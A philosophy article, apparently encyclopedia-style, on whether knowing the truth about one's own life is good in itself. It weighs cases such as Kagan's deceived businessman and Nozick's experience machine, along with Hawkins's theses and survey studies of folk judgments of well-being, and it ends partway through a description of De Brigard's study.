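# Knowing the truth about one's own life as part of well-being

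## What does it mean to say that knowing the truth about your life is good for you?

Philosophers of well-being study what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Some think that knowing the truth about one's own relationships, achievements and circumstances is part of what does. They think this knowledge makes a person better off even when it brings no pleasure and changes nothing else. Others think that false beliefs about these things do no harm to someone who never finds out.

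Philosophers usually introduce the dispute with the example of an ordinary marriage. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, repeats an example from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, in which someone is happy in a relationship and doesn't know that their partner is unfaithful. We can imagine this person as Anna, who married twenty years ago. She enjoys her husband's company, trusts him, and considers the marriage the best thing in her life. He has had affairs for most of that time, but he is kind at home and hides them well, and Anna will die without finding out. Her days feel to her exactly as they would if he were faithful.

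Anna has plenty of pleasure, but she doesn't have a faithful husband, which she presumably wanted. She also doesn't know the truth about the marriage she has built her life around, and the dispute is about whether that ignorance, by itself, makes her worse off. People can be troubled by Anna's situation for many reasons, most of them unrelated to this question, so the question needs some definitions.

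### Good for the person

*Well-being*, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A *prudential good* is something that makes a person's life go better for them; friendship is a plausible example. The word "prudential" comes from the idea of a prudent person as someone who looks after their own long-term interests, and here it has little to do with caution.

Something can be good without being good *for* anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but does the painting no good. A morally better life can also be worse for the person living it. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood imagines Korva, a student who loves meat but has come to believe that buying it from factory farms is wrong, and asks readers to assume she is right. In one future, Korva keeps eating meat, seldom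 thinks about it and feels good about her life. In the other, she gives it up, never enjoys her meals as much again, drifts away from the friends and relatives who tease her, and becomes less healthy because she doesn't know how to plan her new diet. Heathwood expects readers to agree that the second life is morally better but the first is better for Korva. Meaning and excellence can also conflict with well-being, since someone may give up a good deal of comfort to master the jazz trombone.

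These distinctions separate some of what bothers people about Anna's case from the question of whether she is worse off. Her husband is treating her badly, and an observer may find her trust painful to watch or think her life has less dignity than she supposes. All of that could be true without her life going any worse for her. To say that Anna is worse off is to make a further claim about her own interests.

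### Good in itself

Something is *instrumentally* good for a person when it is good because of what it leads to, and *intrinsically* good when it is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference with a chain of "why" questions. Exercise is good because it promotes health, and health is good perhaps because healthy people can enjoy their lives. If the only answer to why enjoyment is good is that it just is, then enjoyment is an intrinsic good. Hardly anyone disputes that pleasure is intrinsically good.

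Heathwood's test for such goods is to imagine a person who gets the thing without its usual effects or accompaniments, and ask whether it still seems good for them. Winning the lottery fails this test, because it does not seem good for a winner who at once loses every penny in a foolish investment. Likewise, a visit to the dentist does nothing for a person with no teeth, and a warm hug does not benefit someone who wants to be left alone. All three are therefore good only because of what normally comes with them.

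This test is harder to run on knowledge of one's own life. If Anna learned about the affairs, she would probably grieve, and she might leave. To isolate the knowledge itself, we have to compare two equally content wives whose husbands are equally unfaithful, where only one wife knows. Such a pair is strange to imagine, and we may be tempted to add that the wife who knows has made peace with the affairs or has knowingly chosen to stay. Those would be further differences between the two women, so any verdict about the pair deserves some caution.

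### What the main theories allow

Philosophers disagree about which things are intrinsically good for people, and so about whether and when knowledge is one of them. Hedonists hold that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain, so knowing is never good in itself, and its value to Anna depends entirely on how it would make her feel. Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants, or what one would want if fully informed. A desire counts as satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction, so knowing is good for Anna if and only if she wants to know. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, describes this as an indirect way of including knowledge in well-being, because knowledge counts only through the person's desire for it.

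Objective list theorists think that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and many include knowledge among these goods. William Frankena's list, which Heathwood reproduces, has an entry for knowledge, true opinion, understanding and wisdom. It also has a separate entry for truth, which Heathwood strikes out as a duplicate because having truth in one's life is presumably just knowing or believing some true things. Perfectionists hold that well-being consists in exercising well the capacities that make us what we are. If acquiring knowledge is one of those capacities, they too can count knowing as good in itself.

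Sumner's own theory is harder to classify, but it does not treat knowing the truth as good in itself. He identifies well-being with *authentic happiness*, which is satisfaction with one's life that is informed and based on one's own values. As Hawkins points out, happiness is "informed" in Sumner's sense so long as new information would not undermine it. Anna's happiness fails this condition if the truth would destroy it, but a wife whose contentment would survive the news meets it even if she never hears the news.

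### The knowledge thesis

Anna lacks *life knowledge*, a person's accurate grasp of the important facts of their own life, such as who loves them, what they have done and how their projects have turned out. The *knowledge thesis* is the claim that life knowledge is in itself good for a person. Hawkins, who calls it the "positive value of knowledge" thesis, finds it intuitively plausible but does not finally commit to it. Hawkins treats it as a placeholder for a family of claims that differ over which facts matter and how firmly a person must grasp them.

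In its simplest form, the thesis is that knowing a fact about your life is good for you, whatever the fact is. On this view, a man benefits from learning that his business has failed, just as he would from learning that it had succeeded. But the bad news also hurts him, and the harm may easily be greater than the benefit. A defender of the thesis can therefore agree that some people are better off, on balance, not knowing some things, but must hold that they still lose something by not knowing.

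This harm doesn't require deception either. Hawkins imagines a parent who develops dementia late in life and forgets the children, but doesn't realise it and so feels no regret. Nobody has lied to this parent, and the children may be thriving. Hawkins still thinks the parent's life is worse, because the memory loss has cut the parent off from the reality of it. This example isolates the harm of not knowing better than Anna's marriage does, because Anna's husband is also unfaithful. Whether infidelity she doesn't know about could harm her in itself is a separate question from whether her ignorance of it does.

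### Three claims that sound similar

The thesis is about what is good for a person, though it is easily mistaken for the claim that people have a moral right to the truth. Watson (2018), in *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media*, explains such rights using the example of a patient whose doctor has tested them for diabetes. The patient has a right to the result, so the doctor has a duty to provide it and must not misstate it. The patient can also waive that right and remain ignorant. The doctor then does no wrong by keeping quiet, yet the patient may still be missing something worth having. A person might also benefit from learning a truth that nobody had a duty to tell them, such as what an old friend, now dead, really thought of them. Anna's husband may well be violating her rights, but a hedonist can accept this and still deny that her ignorance makes her life go worse.

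Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, a phrase Bernard Williams introduced in 1973, and this can also cause confusion. He meant partly that we assess beliefs, unlike other states of mind, by whether they are true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* gives the example that believing snow is black is defective in a way that imagining it is not. By this standard Anna's false belief that her husband is faithful is a bad belief, but it doesn't follow that having it is bad for her. Her mistaken belief about the height of a mountain she will never visit would be defective in the same way, and few people would call that a misfortune. The encyclopedia treats the aim as part of what a belief is, and the value of true beliefs as a separate question.

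The claim that knowledge is useful is the least controversial of the three, and probably the one that most often persuades people. If Anna knew the truth, she could act on it by protecting her savings or her health, or by looking for a better marriage while she still had time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* begins with Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge will. Plato's reply is that knowledge is more stable, since a traveller who merely believes may lose confidence when the road seems to bend the wrong way. Both points are about how useful knowledge is. The knowledge thesis is about the value knowledge has even when it is of no use, as in the case of a dying woman who can no longer do anything with the truth about her marriage. Because the two kinds of value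 are independent, evidence that true beliefs usually help people doesn't support the thesis, and evidence that some false beliefs help people doesn't refute it.

Wanting badly to know something also doesn't show that knowing it would be good for you, unless a desire theory of well-being is correct. Hawkins says she wants to know what becomes of her loved ones whether or not the knowledge would be of any benefit, and suspects that many people want to know things regardless of whether it would be good for them.

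### Knowing physics and knowing one's own life

Philosophers who include knowledge on a list of goods have usually meant theoretical knowledge, such as what one learns by studying physics or history. Hawkins traces this tradition back to Aristotle and sets it aside. Life knowledge is a different candidate for the list, and a person can accept either kind of knowledge as a good without accepting the other.

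*Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood, 2014) describes Henry, who reads a philosophy book whose author says that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life. Wanting a good life, he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He doesn't care about what he has learned or about having learned it, it has no practical use to him, and he reports that it "does nothing for me". Heathwood uses the example to test the idea that things can be good for people regardless of their attitudes, and many readers will judge that Henry has gained nothing. But that judgment is about knowledge of insects. It is a further step to say the same of a man who learns, with equal indifference, that his children love him, because that fact is about his own life.

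Conversely, Anna might be a distinguished physicist with more theoretical knowledge than almost anyone alive and still be just as wrong about her marriage. If general knowledge is good for people, she has a great deal of that good, but she still lacks the knowledge about her own life that the knowledge thesis is about.

Self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of one's own character, values and attitudes, is closer to life knowledge. In *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel argues that it is valuable in itself, against the philosopher Quassim Cassam, who thinks it matters only for what it helps people get. Life knowledge includes some self-knowledge, since knowing what one has done often involves knowing why, but it also includes much that is outside one's own mind. For example, Anna could understand her own character perfectly and still be wrong about her husband.

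General knowledge and knowledge of one's own life are not always easy to separate. In *The Elements Of Well-being*, Hooker describes a man who is satisfied with his life because he believes that he has good friends, knows a lot about science, history and metaphysics, and has created things of enduring value. Suppose he is wrong on every count. His ignorance of metaphysics is a gap in his general knowledge, but his false beliefs that he understands it and that he has good friends are mistakes about his own life. Some facts belong to both kinds. If a physicist has spent forty years on a single theory, whether the theory is true is a question of physics and also a large part of how the physicist's life has turned out.

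## What is bad about being happily deceived?

Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued against hedonism using examples like Anna's marriage, in which someone enjoys a life that isn't what they think it is and never finds out. Most philosophers who write about these people think they are missing something important. It is less clear what that is, because the people in the examples tend to lack several good things at once.

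### The main cases

Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, summarizes Shelly Kagan's example of two businessmen. Both men die thinking that they had everything they wanted: a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and community were using him, and his business partner had been stealing from the company, which will soon be bankrupt. The two lives felt the same from the inside, so a hedonist has to conclude that they went equally well for both men. Readers usually think that the undeceived man had the better life.

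Nagel (1970), in *Death*, discusses deception while asking whether death can be bad for the person who dies. One reason to doubt this is that the dead don't mind being dead, and perhaps nothing can be bad for people unless they find it unpleasant. Nagel replies that this principle, familiar from the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you, would also imply that a man suffers no misfortune when his friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, so long as this never causes him any suffering. Nagel proposes instead that some misfortunes are relations between a person and circumstances elsewhere, so they don't have to affect the person's mind at all.

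In a later, longer version of the essay, Nagel added that he finds it natural to think we are unhappy to discover a betrayal because being betrayed is bad, and not the other way round. If betrayal were bad for the man only because finding out would hurt, his pain would be hard to make sense of, since he would be reacting to something that had done him no harm until he reacted to it. It makes more sense to think that he is upset because he has learned of something bad that had been going on all along.

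A hedonist can answer that people are often reasonably upset about things that are not bad for *them*, such as an earthquake in a distant country. The betrayed man might be grieving over his friends' contempt because it is a rotten way to treat anyone. So Nagel's remark makes it plausible that the betrayal was bad before he discovered it, but concluding that it was bad for him takes a further step. The remark also concerns betrayal rather than ignorance. The man may well mind that he was the last to know, but he mostly minds what his friends did.

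In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that stimulates your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached. You pick your experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and while you are inside you believe everything is really happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life and gives three reasons for refusing. First, we want to write the novel or make the friend, not merely feel as if we had. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind nor anything else. Third, the machine would confine us to a world other people had made up.

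In 1989, Nozick returned to the experience machine and added a case that needs no technology. He argues that we would not wish for our children a life whose great satisfactions all depended on deceptions they would never detect. He imagines an artist whose critics and friends only pretend to admire the work, whose partner has secret affairs, and whose children detest their parent. According to Nozick, such a person wants to actually be admired and loved, not merely to take pleasure in it, and takes that pleasure because the admiration and love seem real.

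Fletcher gives a more recent case in *Knowing What's Good for You*. Delphine believes she is married to a wonderful man. In fact the police have mistaken her for someone else and are monitoring her. Her husband is an undercover officer who doesn't care about her at all, and her friends are undercover officers too. Fletcher accepts that Delphine is presumably very happy but thinks we would pity her, not envy her. He adds that her husband knows better than she does how well her life is going, which is awkward for anyone who thinks people are the best judges of their own well-being.

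### The experience machine as an argument

Philosophers have used the experience machine to argue against hedonism and every other theory on which only states of mind are good or bad for us in themselves. Life in the machine would be at least as pleasant as life outside it, so if only experience mattered to how well our lives go, we would have no self-interested reason to stay out. But most people think they have such a reason, and these philosophers conclude that something else must matter too.

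The last step needs care, because people can want things that aren't good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the fact that most people care about reality doesn't entail that reality is good for anyone. The entry recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which people care so widely about contact with reality because it is valuable. The argument's strength then depends on how much better this explanation is than its rivals. People might instead distrust the machine, dislike big changes, or feel that they can't abandon their families. Nozick tries to exclude some of these explanations by stipulation. For instance, he says that other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. But readers may not ignore a consideration just because they are told to, and experiments in which small changes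 to the story changed people's answers have made many philosophers more cautious about the argument.

Another difficulty is that Nozick originally asked what matters *to us* besides our experiences, and many things matter to us besides our own well-being. A novelist might refuse to plug in because she wants to produce a real book, even if writing it will make her miserable. Her refusal would be evidence of what she values, but not necessarily of what is good for her.

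Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little support to the knowledge thesis in particular. The person in the tank doesn't know the truth about her life, but she also has no friends there, does nothing, and achieves nothing. If she always remembered where she was, she would have an accurate picture of her life, but most of what bothered Nozick about it would remain.

Some philosophers have revised the case to remove the decision to plug in. Roger Crisp and Eden Lin, whose versions the encyclopedia describes, each ask us to compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one in the real world and the other in a machine. These versions leave out the big change that might frighten people, and they have the same structure as Kagan's case, which also compares a real life with an illusory one that feels the same.

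### Two losses in one life

Hawkins noticed that these examples are ambiguous. Delphine wants a husband who loves her, and she doesn't have one. She also has no idea that she doesn't have one. If we think her life is going badly, we could be responding to either of these facts or to both, and the same goes for the businessman and the person in the tank. Philosophers had usually concluded from such cases that "more than mental states" matters to well-being and left it there. Hawkins thinks they should also say what else matters, and distinguishes the knowledge thesis from two claims about events:

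- The *unknown-events thesis*: events can make a life better or worse for a person who never learns of them.
- The *known-events thesis*: events can make a life better or worse for a person only if that person knows of them.

Hawkins calls these two views "mind-independent events matter" and the "conditional value of events". They contradict each other, but the knowledge thesis is compatible with either.

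The three theses give different accounts of what is wrong with Delphine's life. On the unknown-events thesis, her husband's indifference is bad for her even though she doesn't know about it. On the known-events thesis, it does her no harm while she is unaware of it, but she is still worse off than a woman whose husband loves her, because she lacks a good that the other woman has. On the knowledge thesis, it is bad for Delphine to be wrong about one of the most important facts of her life.

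To show how much these ideas differ, Hawkins considers four lives that are identical except in whether one desire is satisfied or frustrated and whether the person knows which. If the person has no wish to know, a desire theorist, who accepts the unknown-events thesis, ranks the two lives with the satisfied desire equal first. Someone who cared only about knowledge would rank the two lives with knowledge equal first, even though in one of them the person knows that the desire has been frustrated. The known-events thesis, taken alone, puts the life in which the person knows the desire is satisfied first, the two lives without knowledge equal second, and the life in which the person knows it is frustrated last.

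Real people usually do want to know, so a desire theorist can count both of Delphine's losses. Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* describes someone who strongly wants not to be deceived by other people. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all our preferences about our own lives, this person is worse off if their belief that nobody is deceiving them is false. On Preference-Hedonism, which counts only preferences about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection, it makes no difference whether the belief is false. A Success Theorist can therefore say that Delphine has been denied both the marriage and the honesty she wanted, though the lack of honesty counts as a loss only because she wanted it.

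In the 1989 text, Nozick insists that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. A desire theorist cannot accept this, and it brings Nozick close to the knowledge thesis. But the connection he means is broader than knowledge, since it includes acting on the world and changing it.

### An example with numbers

To illustrate the differences, suppose that being loved by one's partner is worth +10 and being unloved −10. Believing one is loved brings pleasure worth +5, and believing one is unloved brings unhappiness worth −5. A true belief about whether one is loved is worth +3. The table adds pleasure to each thesis in turn. Only the two rows for events count love or its absence, and only the row for knowledge counts true belief.

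| | Loved and knows it | Unloved and knows it | Unloved but believes otherwise | Loved but believes otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure alone | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Pleasure plus the unknown-events thesis | 15 | −15 | −5 | 5 |
| Pleasure plus the known-events thesis | 15 | −15 | 5 | −5 |
| Pleasure plus the knowledge thesis | 8 | −2 | 5 | −5 |

The third column shows Delphine's scores. Her pleasure is worth 5 on every view. On the unknown-events thesis, her husband's indifference takes off 10, which leaves −5. Her score stays at 5 on the known-events thesis, because she doesn't know about his indifference, and on the knowledge thesis, because she has no true belief to add.

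A hedonist gives Delphine's life the same score as the life of a wife who is loved and knows it. On each of the three theses, the loved wife's life scores higher, by 20, 10 or 3 points. So anyone who judges Delphine's life to be worse has a reason to reject hedonism, but not yet a reason to prefer one of the three theses to the others. Kagan's example of the businessmen has the same limitation, because it compares someone in the first column with someone in the third.

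Suppose that a friend tells Delphine the truth. She moves from the third column to the second, and her score falls whichever thesis is correct. On the unknown-events thesis it falls by 10, all of it lost pleasure. On the known-events thesis it falls by 20, because her husband's indifference now counts against her too. On the knowledge thesis it falls by only 7, since the true belief makes up for some of the pain. Delphine would have been better off with a husband who loved her, but her friend cannot give her that. A deceived life can therefore be worse than a genuine one even though telling the person the truth does not help.

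The size of these effects depends on the figures. If a true belief were worth more than 10, telling Delphine would make her better off on the knowledge thesis, even though it hurt. On the other two, the truth has no value of its own that could outweigh the pain. It could still be useful to her, for example if it led her to leave and find someone better, but the table leaves out such later effects. Whether people should pass on painful truths depends heavily on them.

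### Can something you never hear of be good or bad for you?

The unknown-events thesis looks least attractive in the fourth column, which covers people who are loved but don't believe it. Its defenders must say that such a person is doing better than one who is happily deceived (5 to −5 in the example).

In a companion case from Fletcher, Hillary is a research scientist who wants Leicester City to win the Premier League, her colleagues to recognise her research, and her self-published fiction to do well. All three happen while she is alone on a long expedition with no contact with the outside world. Because they were unlikely, she is confident that none of them has happened, and she is very unhappy. A desire theorist has to say that Hillary is doing well. Fletcher takes her case as a reason to doubt that satisfying people's desires is enough to benefit them. But her misery complicates the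 case, because anyone who thinks that feelings matter at all will find something wrong with her life, even if they also think that her unknown successes are good for her.

Hawkins gives a better example, in which a parent has devoted years to bringing up her children and wants her parenting to have helped them flourish. It has, but they now live far away and she can't find out how they are. This is good for the children, and she would be pleased to know of it, but Hawkins finds it strange to say that it benefits *her*. Parfit describes a similar case, in which someone hopes that a sick stranger will recover, never meets the stranger again, and never hears about the cure. Parfit also finds it implausible that the cure makes the well-wisher's life go better. He therefore proposes counting only desires about one's own life. This excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery but may not exclude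 the parent's desire, which is partly about what she herself has done.

Hawkins offers the known-events thesis as a way to avoid such results. If someone wants to run a marathon, runs one and knows it, Hawkins thinks that having run it adds value to the runner's life and that the runner's awareness only gives access to that value, so the thesis isn't a form of hedonism. The thesis also implies that nothing can benefit or harm people after they die, which Hawkins counts as an advantage. Nagel would disagree, because he thinks that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead person.

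Nagel's remark about betrayal is awkward for the known-events thesis as well as for hedonism. If betrayal does a man no harm until he discovers it, then the discovery seems to be what makes it bad for him. A defender of the thesis can reply, as with the marathon, that the betrayal is what is bad and the discovery only makes it part of his life. This reply keeps part of Nagel's idea, because the man is still unhappy about something other than his own unhappiness. But it gives up the thought that he was unfortunate all along, which is what draws many people to such cases.

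The known-events thesis also seems to give people a reason to avoid bad news. Hawkins has two replies. The first is that we have little control over what we learn and usually can't tell in advance whether news will be good or bad, so the only sure way to avoid bad news would be to avoid learning anything, and we would then miss as many goods as evils. The second is to combine the known-events thesis with the knowledge thesis, so that learning something bad is good for us in one way and bad in another. Hawkins says that this "actually seems right". In the numerical example, the combination would give Delphine −12 instead of −15 after she learns the truth. She would still lose heavily by learning it, so the second reply only reduces the problem. Hawkins remains undecided about the known-events thesis.

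These choices do not follow the usual division between theories of well-being. For example, an objective list theorist who thinks health is good in itself could hold that an undetected disease is bad for someone who dies in an accident before the first symptom, and would then be accepting the unknown-events thesis. Other philosophers hold that well-being consists in *enjoying* things that are objectively good. Since it is hard to enjoy something without knowing about it, Hawkins places them closer to the known-events thesis.

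### Weijers's objections to the businessman

All of this assumes that our judgements about deceived people are worth explaining. Weijers argues that we can learn nothing about well-being from the businessman case because it is so badly designed, and raises two objections to its structure.

He calls one of them the *freebie problem*. The two businessmen enjoy themselves equally, and one of them also has the truth. Suppose you are 95 per cent sure that only experiences matter. You should still prefer the undeceived life, because deception might be bad in itself and you give up nothing by avoiding it. So we should expect even nearly convinced hedonists to prefer that life. Weijers shows how little such a comparison proves by applying it to a different theory, on which only truth, beauty, friendship and the proper appreciation of them are good for us. Take two lives with equal amounts of all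 these, one very happy and the other very sad. Even a firm believer in the theory should pick the happy life, but nobody would treat that choice as a refutation of the theory.

The objection is a good one when people are asked which life they would prefer, as in Weijers's wording, but it is weaker when they are asked how well each life went. A cautious hedonist would choose the undeceived life while thinking that it probably went no better than the other, and most people don't talk about the deceived businessman that way. Caution also explains only a mild preference. In the numerical example, the largest gap between a genuine and a deceived life was 20 points. For someone who gives the unknown-events thesis a 5 per cent chance and hedonism a 95 per cent chance, the expected value of that gap is 1 point. They would need some other reason to choose the genuine life if the deceived one were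 4 or 5 points more pleasant.

Weijers recommends roughly this kind of test, in which the deceived life contains extra happiness and readers have to weigh that happiness against not being deceived. He admits that it is hard to say how much happiness to add, because that depends on how confident one can reasonably be in any theory of value.

His other objection is that nobody could live the life Kagan describes. So much deception would be hard to miss, and it would affect the man's experiences even if he never worked out why. For instance, his wife's hugs would be less tender. Kagan can stipulate that the two lives feel the same, but readers may be unable to believe it, and then they are comparing a happier life with a sadder one. Weijers adds that we can't ignore what we know about the man. The affairs we know of in real life are the ones that were discovered, and they usually ended badly,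 so our gut reaction may come from expecting a bad ending, which this story doesn't have.

Weijers wrote a replacement to avoid these problems. Jenny and Fred are a married couple who love discussing the case against religion. A few years into the marriage, Fred secretly becomes a believer in an obscure faith based overseas. He watches its services online when Jenny is out, but carries on with the conversations because he knows how much she enjoys them. His new religion celebrates marriage, so he also tries harder as a husband, and Jenny ends up happier than she would have been. They die together in a ballooning accident, and she never finds out. A second Jenny has a husband who took up an online game instead. Nobody deceives her about anything important, but her marriage is more ordinary and she is less happy. Weijers asks which Jenny had the better life and whether readers still side with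 the undeceived person.

The story is much easier to believe than Kagan's, but it is flawed too, because the first Jenny has a better relationship as well as more happiness. Her husband shows her more love. Many of the philosophers Weijers argues against think a loving relationship is good for a person in itself, so they could choose the first Jenny for that reason alone. Choosing her also doesn't show that the deception did her no harm, since she could have gained more than she lost. At most, the choice would show that deception about a partner's religion is not bad enough to outweigh what Fred's efforts added.

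### Reacting to the wrong

When we say that the businessman's life went badly, we may be condemning his family and partner, who treat him abominably. One difference Weijers lists between the two stories is that the businessman's deceivers are selfish and wrong him, whereas Fred means well and perhaps doesn't wrong Jenny at all. Readers may also think less of the businessman for not noticing the deception. Weijers considered a simpler revision, in which a man's wife has an affair and the extra time alone makes him happier, but thinks readers would see the husband as a dupe and rate his life lower for that.

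Morality can affect the comparison in another way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that we may prefer a real life to one in a machine because the real life is morally better, since only the person living it contributes something to the world. This is less of a problem for Kagan's case, because a deceived businessman can still employ people and pay his taxes.

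Despite both points, the deceived may still be worse off, because an act that wrongs someone can also harm them, and usually does. But a case that involves a wrongdoer is poor evidence about ignorance when a case without one is available, such as Hawkins's example of a parent with dementia who forgets the children and doesn't realise it. Kagan himself has moved away from the usual reading of such cases. In 1992 he argued that only facts about someone's own mind or body can make them better or worse off. *Me and My Life* (Kagan 1994) distinguishes a person's being well off from that person's life going well.

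### A cleaner case

To test the knowledge thesis, we need two people who differ only in what they know. Their lives should contain the same events and the same amount of enjoyment. Nobody should have lied to either of them, neither should be to blame for not knowing, and the knowledge should be of no practical use.

Imagine two retired foresters, Ines and Ruth, who each spent twenty years planting an oak wood on a remote island. Storms have since flattened both woods. Ines gets a letter with the news, but Ruth's letter is lost at sea, and Ruth goes on believing that her trees are standing. Ines is sad for a while, but she also has some good luck that Ruth doesn't, so overall they enjoy the rest of their lives equally. Both are too old to replant. Suppose also that neither woman wonders how her wood is doing, since otherwise a desire theorist could say that Ines benefits from getting an answer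 she wanted.

The three theses now give different results, which can be scored using the earlier figures of +5 for each woman's enjoyment, −10 for a ruined wood and +3 for a true belief. On the unknown-events thesis the women are equally badly off, at −5 each, because both woods are gone. On the known-events thesis Ines is worse off, at −5 to Ruth's 5, because the loss of the wood counts only against the woman who knows of it. On the knowledge thesis Ines is better off, at 8 to Ruth's 5, because only she has the true belief.

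The freebie problem is also less serious here. A reader who is unsure which theory is right can't choose Ines as the safe option, because on one plausible view her knowledge is what makes her worse off. This depends on the news being bad. If both woods had flourished and only Ines had heard, she would be better off on both the known-events thesis and the knowledge thesis, so we couldn't use the case to distinguish between them.

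It is much harder to be confident that Ines is better off than Ruth than that one of Kagan's two businessmen is better off than the other. This may be partly because the example is strange and partly because a wood matters less than a marriage. But Ruth is just as ignorant of the fate of her life's work as the deceived businessman is of his. If her ignorance alone seems a small misfortune, or none, then much of our pity for him is probably about his wife, his children and his partner rather than his ignorance of the truth about them.

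## Do most people think a deceived life goes worse?

Philosophers who discuss Kagan's businessman or Nozick's machine often say what most people would think of these cases. Since about 2010, a few researchers have checked by giving such stories to students and paid online participants. Most respondents judge a life mainly by how it feels to the person living it. Many also think a cheerful man is doing less well once they learn that his friends secretly despise him. But we don't know whether his ignorance alone would lead them to think so, because none of the researchers compared two people who differ only in what they know.

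### The cheerful man whose friends despise him

Kneer and Haybron's *Happiness and well-being* (2024) came closest to testing Kagan's case. According to *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024), participants in the first two experiments read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied with his life, and rated him. They then learned that his family and friends secretly despise him, and rated him again. Some ratings were of how happy he was, and others were of whether he was doing well or had a good or enviable life.

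On every term, the ratings depended far more on the man's state of mind than on his circumstances. For about two thirds of participants, circumstances made no difference to whether someone counted as "happy". Circumstances made substantially more difference to "doing well", "good life" and "enviable life". Kneer and Haybron conclude that people have a purely psychological idea of being happy and a broader idea, close to what philosophers call well-being, that includes happiness as one part. In two further experiments, they paired good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. State of mind again mattered much more, though they call the effect of circumstances "sizeable".

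This result doesn't fit well with what either side would expect. If ordinary people were hedonists about well-being, the revelation should not have changed how well they thought the man was doing. But having everyone you love despise you is about as bad as circumstances get, and philosophers who use such cases would probably have expected it to matter more than his good mood. The design may even exaggerate the effect, because people who rate a man, learn one new fact about him and then rate him again may suspect that the researchers expect a different answer.

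Answers also depend on whether people are asked about happiness or well-being. In an early informal survey by Haybron, which Joshua Knobe describes in *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, people said that a deluded man was happy but did not have well-being. In his own summary, *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron warns that answers about well-being depend heavily on subtle differences in wording.

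The phrase "good life" is a particularly poor guide to whether people think a life goes well for the person living it. For *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron asked 283 people to compare pairs of equally contented characters, such as a slave-owning planter in the early nineteenth-century American South and a doctor from the same region. Most participants rated the good and bad characters as equally happy and as doing equally well, but few thought they led equally good lives. The average gap was 0.43 standard deviations for "doing well" and 1.02 for "leads a good life". So when people say that a deceived man doesn't have a good life, they may mean something wider than that his life is going badly for him. "Enviable" has a similar problem, because we might not envy a man whom everyone laughs at even if we thought the laughter did him no harm. "Doing well" is the best of the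 three phrases, and the deception did affect people's ratings of it.

However, participants learn from the revelation both that the man isn't loved and that he wrongly believes he is. As with Delphine, a lower rating therefore counts against hedonism but doesn't favour the knowledge thesis over the two theses about events.

### Happiness against success and satisfied desires

Bronsteen and colleagues measured how much weight people give to things other than happiness, though they didn't test deception. Each of the 1,253 participants read one version of the life of Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. They then answered "How well did Richard's life go for him?" on a scale from 1 (not well at all) to 7 (very well). The researchers varied Richard's happiness, his achievements or whether he had the career he wanted, and tried to hold the other two fixed.

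| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Happiness made the biggest difference, but the other factors also mattered. The painter in the achievement stories "doesn't care about achievement or recognition" and is very happy throughout, yet people rated his life 1.3 points lower when his paintings were poor and unknown. This seems to support an objective list theory, on which achievement is good even for people who don't care about it. But the unsuccessful painter also has to support himself by other means, so some readers may have pictured him short of money or of time to paint.

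In a second study, 1,128 people read about someone who was happy but lacked the other goods, or who had the other goods but was unhappy. For example, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and enjoys her days, but always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another version, she is that ballerina and is miserable. Happy characters scored 5.57 on average if they hadn't got what they wanted and 5.02 if they had achieved little. Unhappy characters scored 3.71 if they had got what they wanted and 3.89 if they had achieved a lot.

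It is hard to know whether these comparisons are fair, because nobody can say whether Jenny's misery in Paris is as extreme as her success. Bronsteen and colleagues therefore trust a regression more, which estimates how strongly each factor predicts the ratings when the others are held constant. The factors were participants' own judgements of how happy, successful and satisfied each character was. In the stories that set happiness against desire, perceived happiness had a weight of 0.66, compared with 0.18 for success and 0.09 for getting what one wanted.

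The cases of Richard and Jenny show that most people think well-being depends on other things besides happiness, and roughly how much more happiness counts than those things. But Richard and Jenny both know how their lives have turned out, so their cases don't show whether people think ignorance makes a life go worse.

### Choosing a machine

Researchers have run more surveys on the experience machine than on any other case. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave Nozick's original version to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version and, in another version, replaced the machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences.

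De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. Students imagined learning that they had been in a machine all their lives, and said whether they wanted to leave. One group was told nothing about the life outside, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and a third that they were really rich artists in Monaco. Each group had only 24 students.

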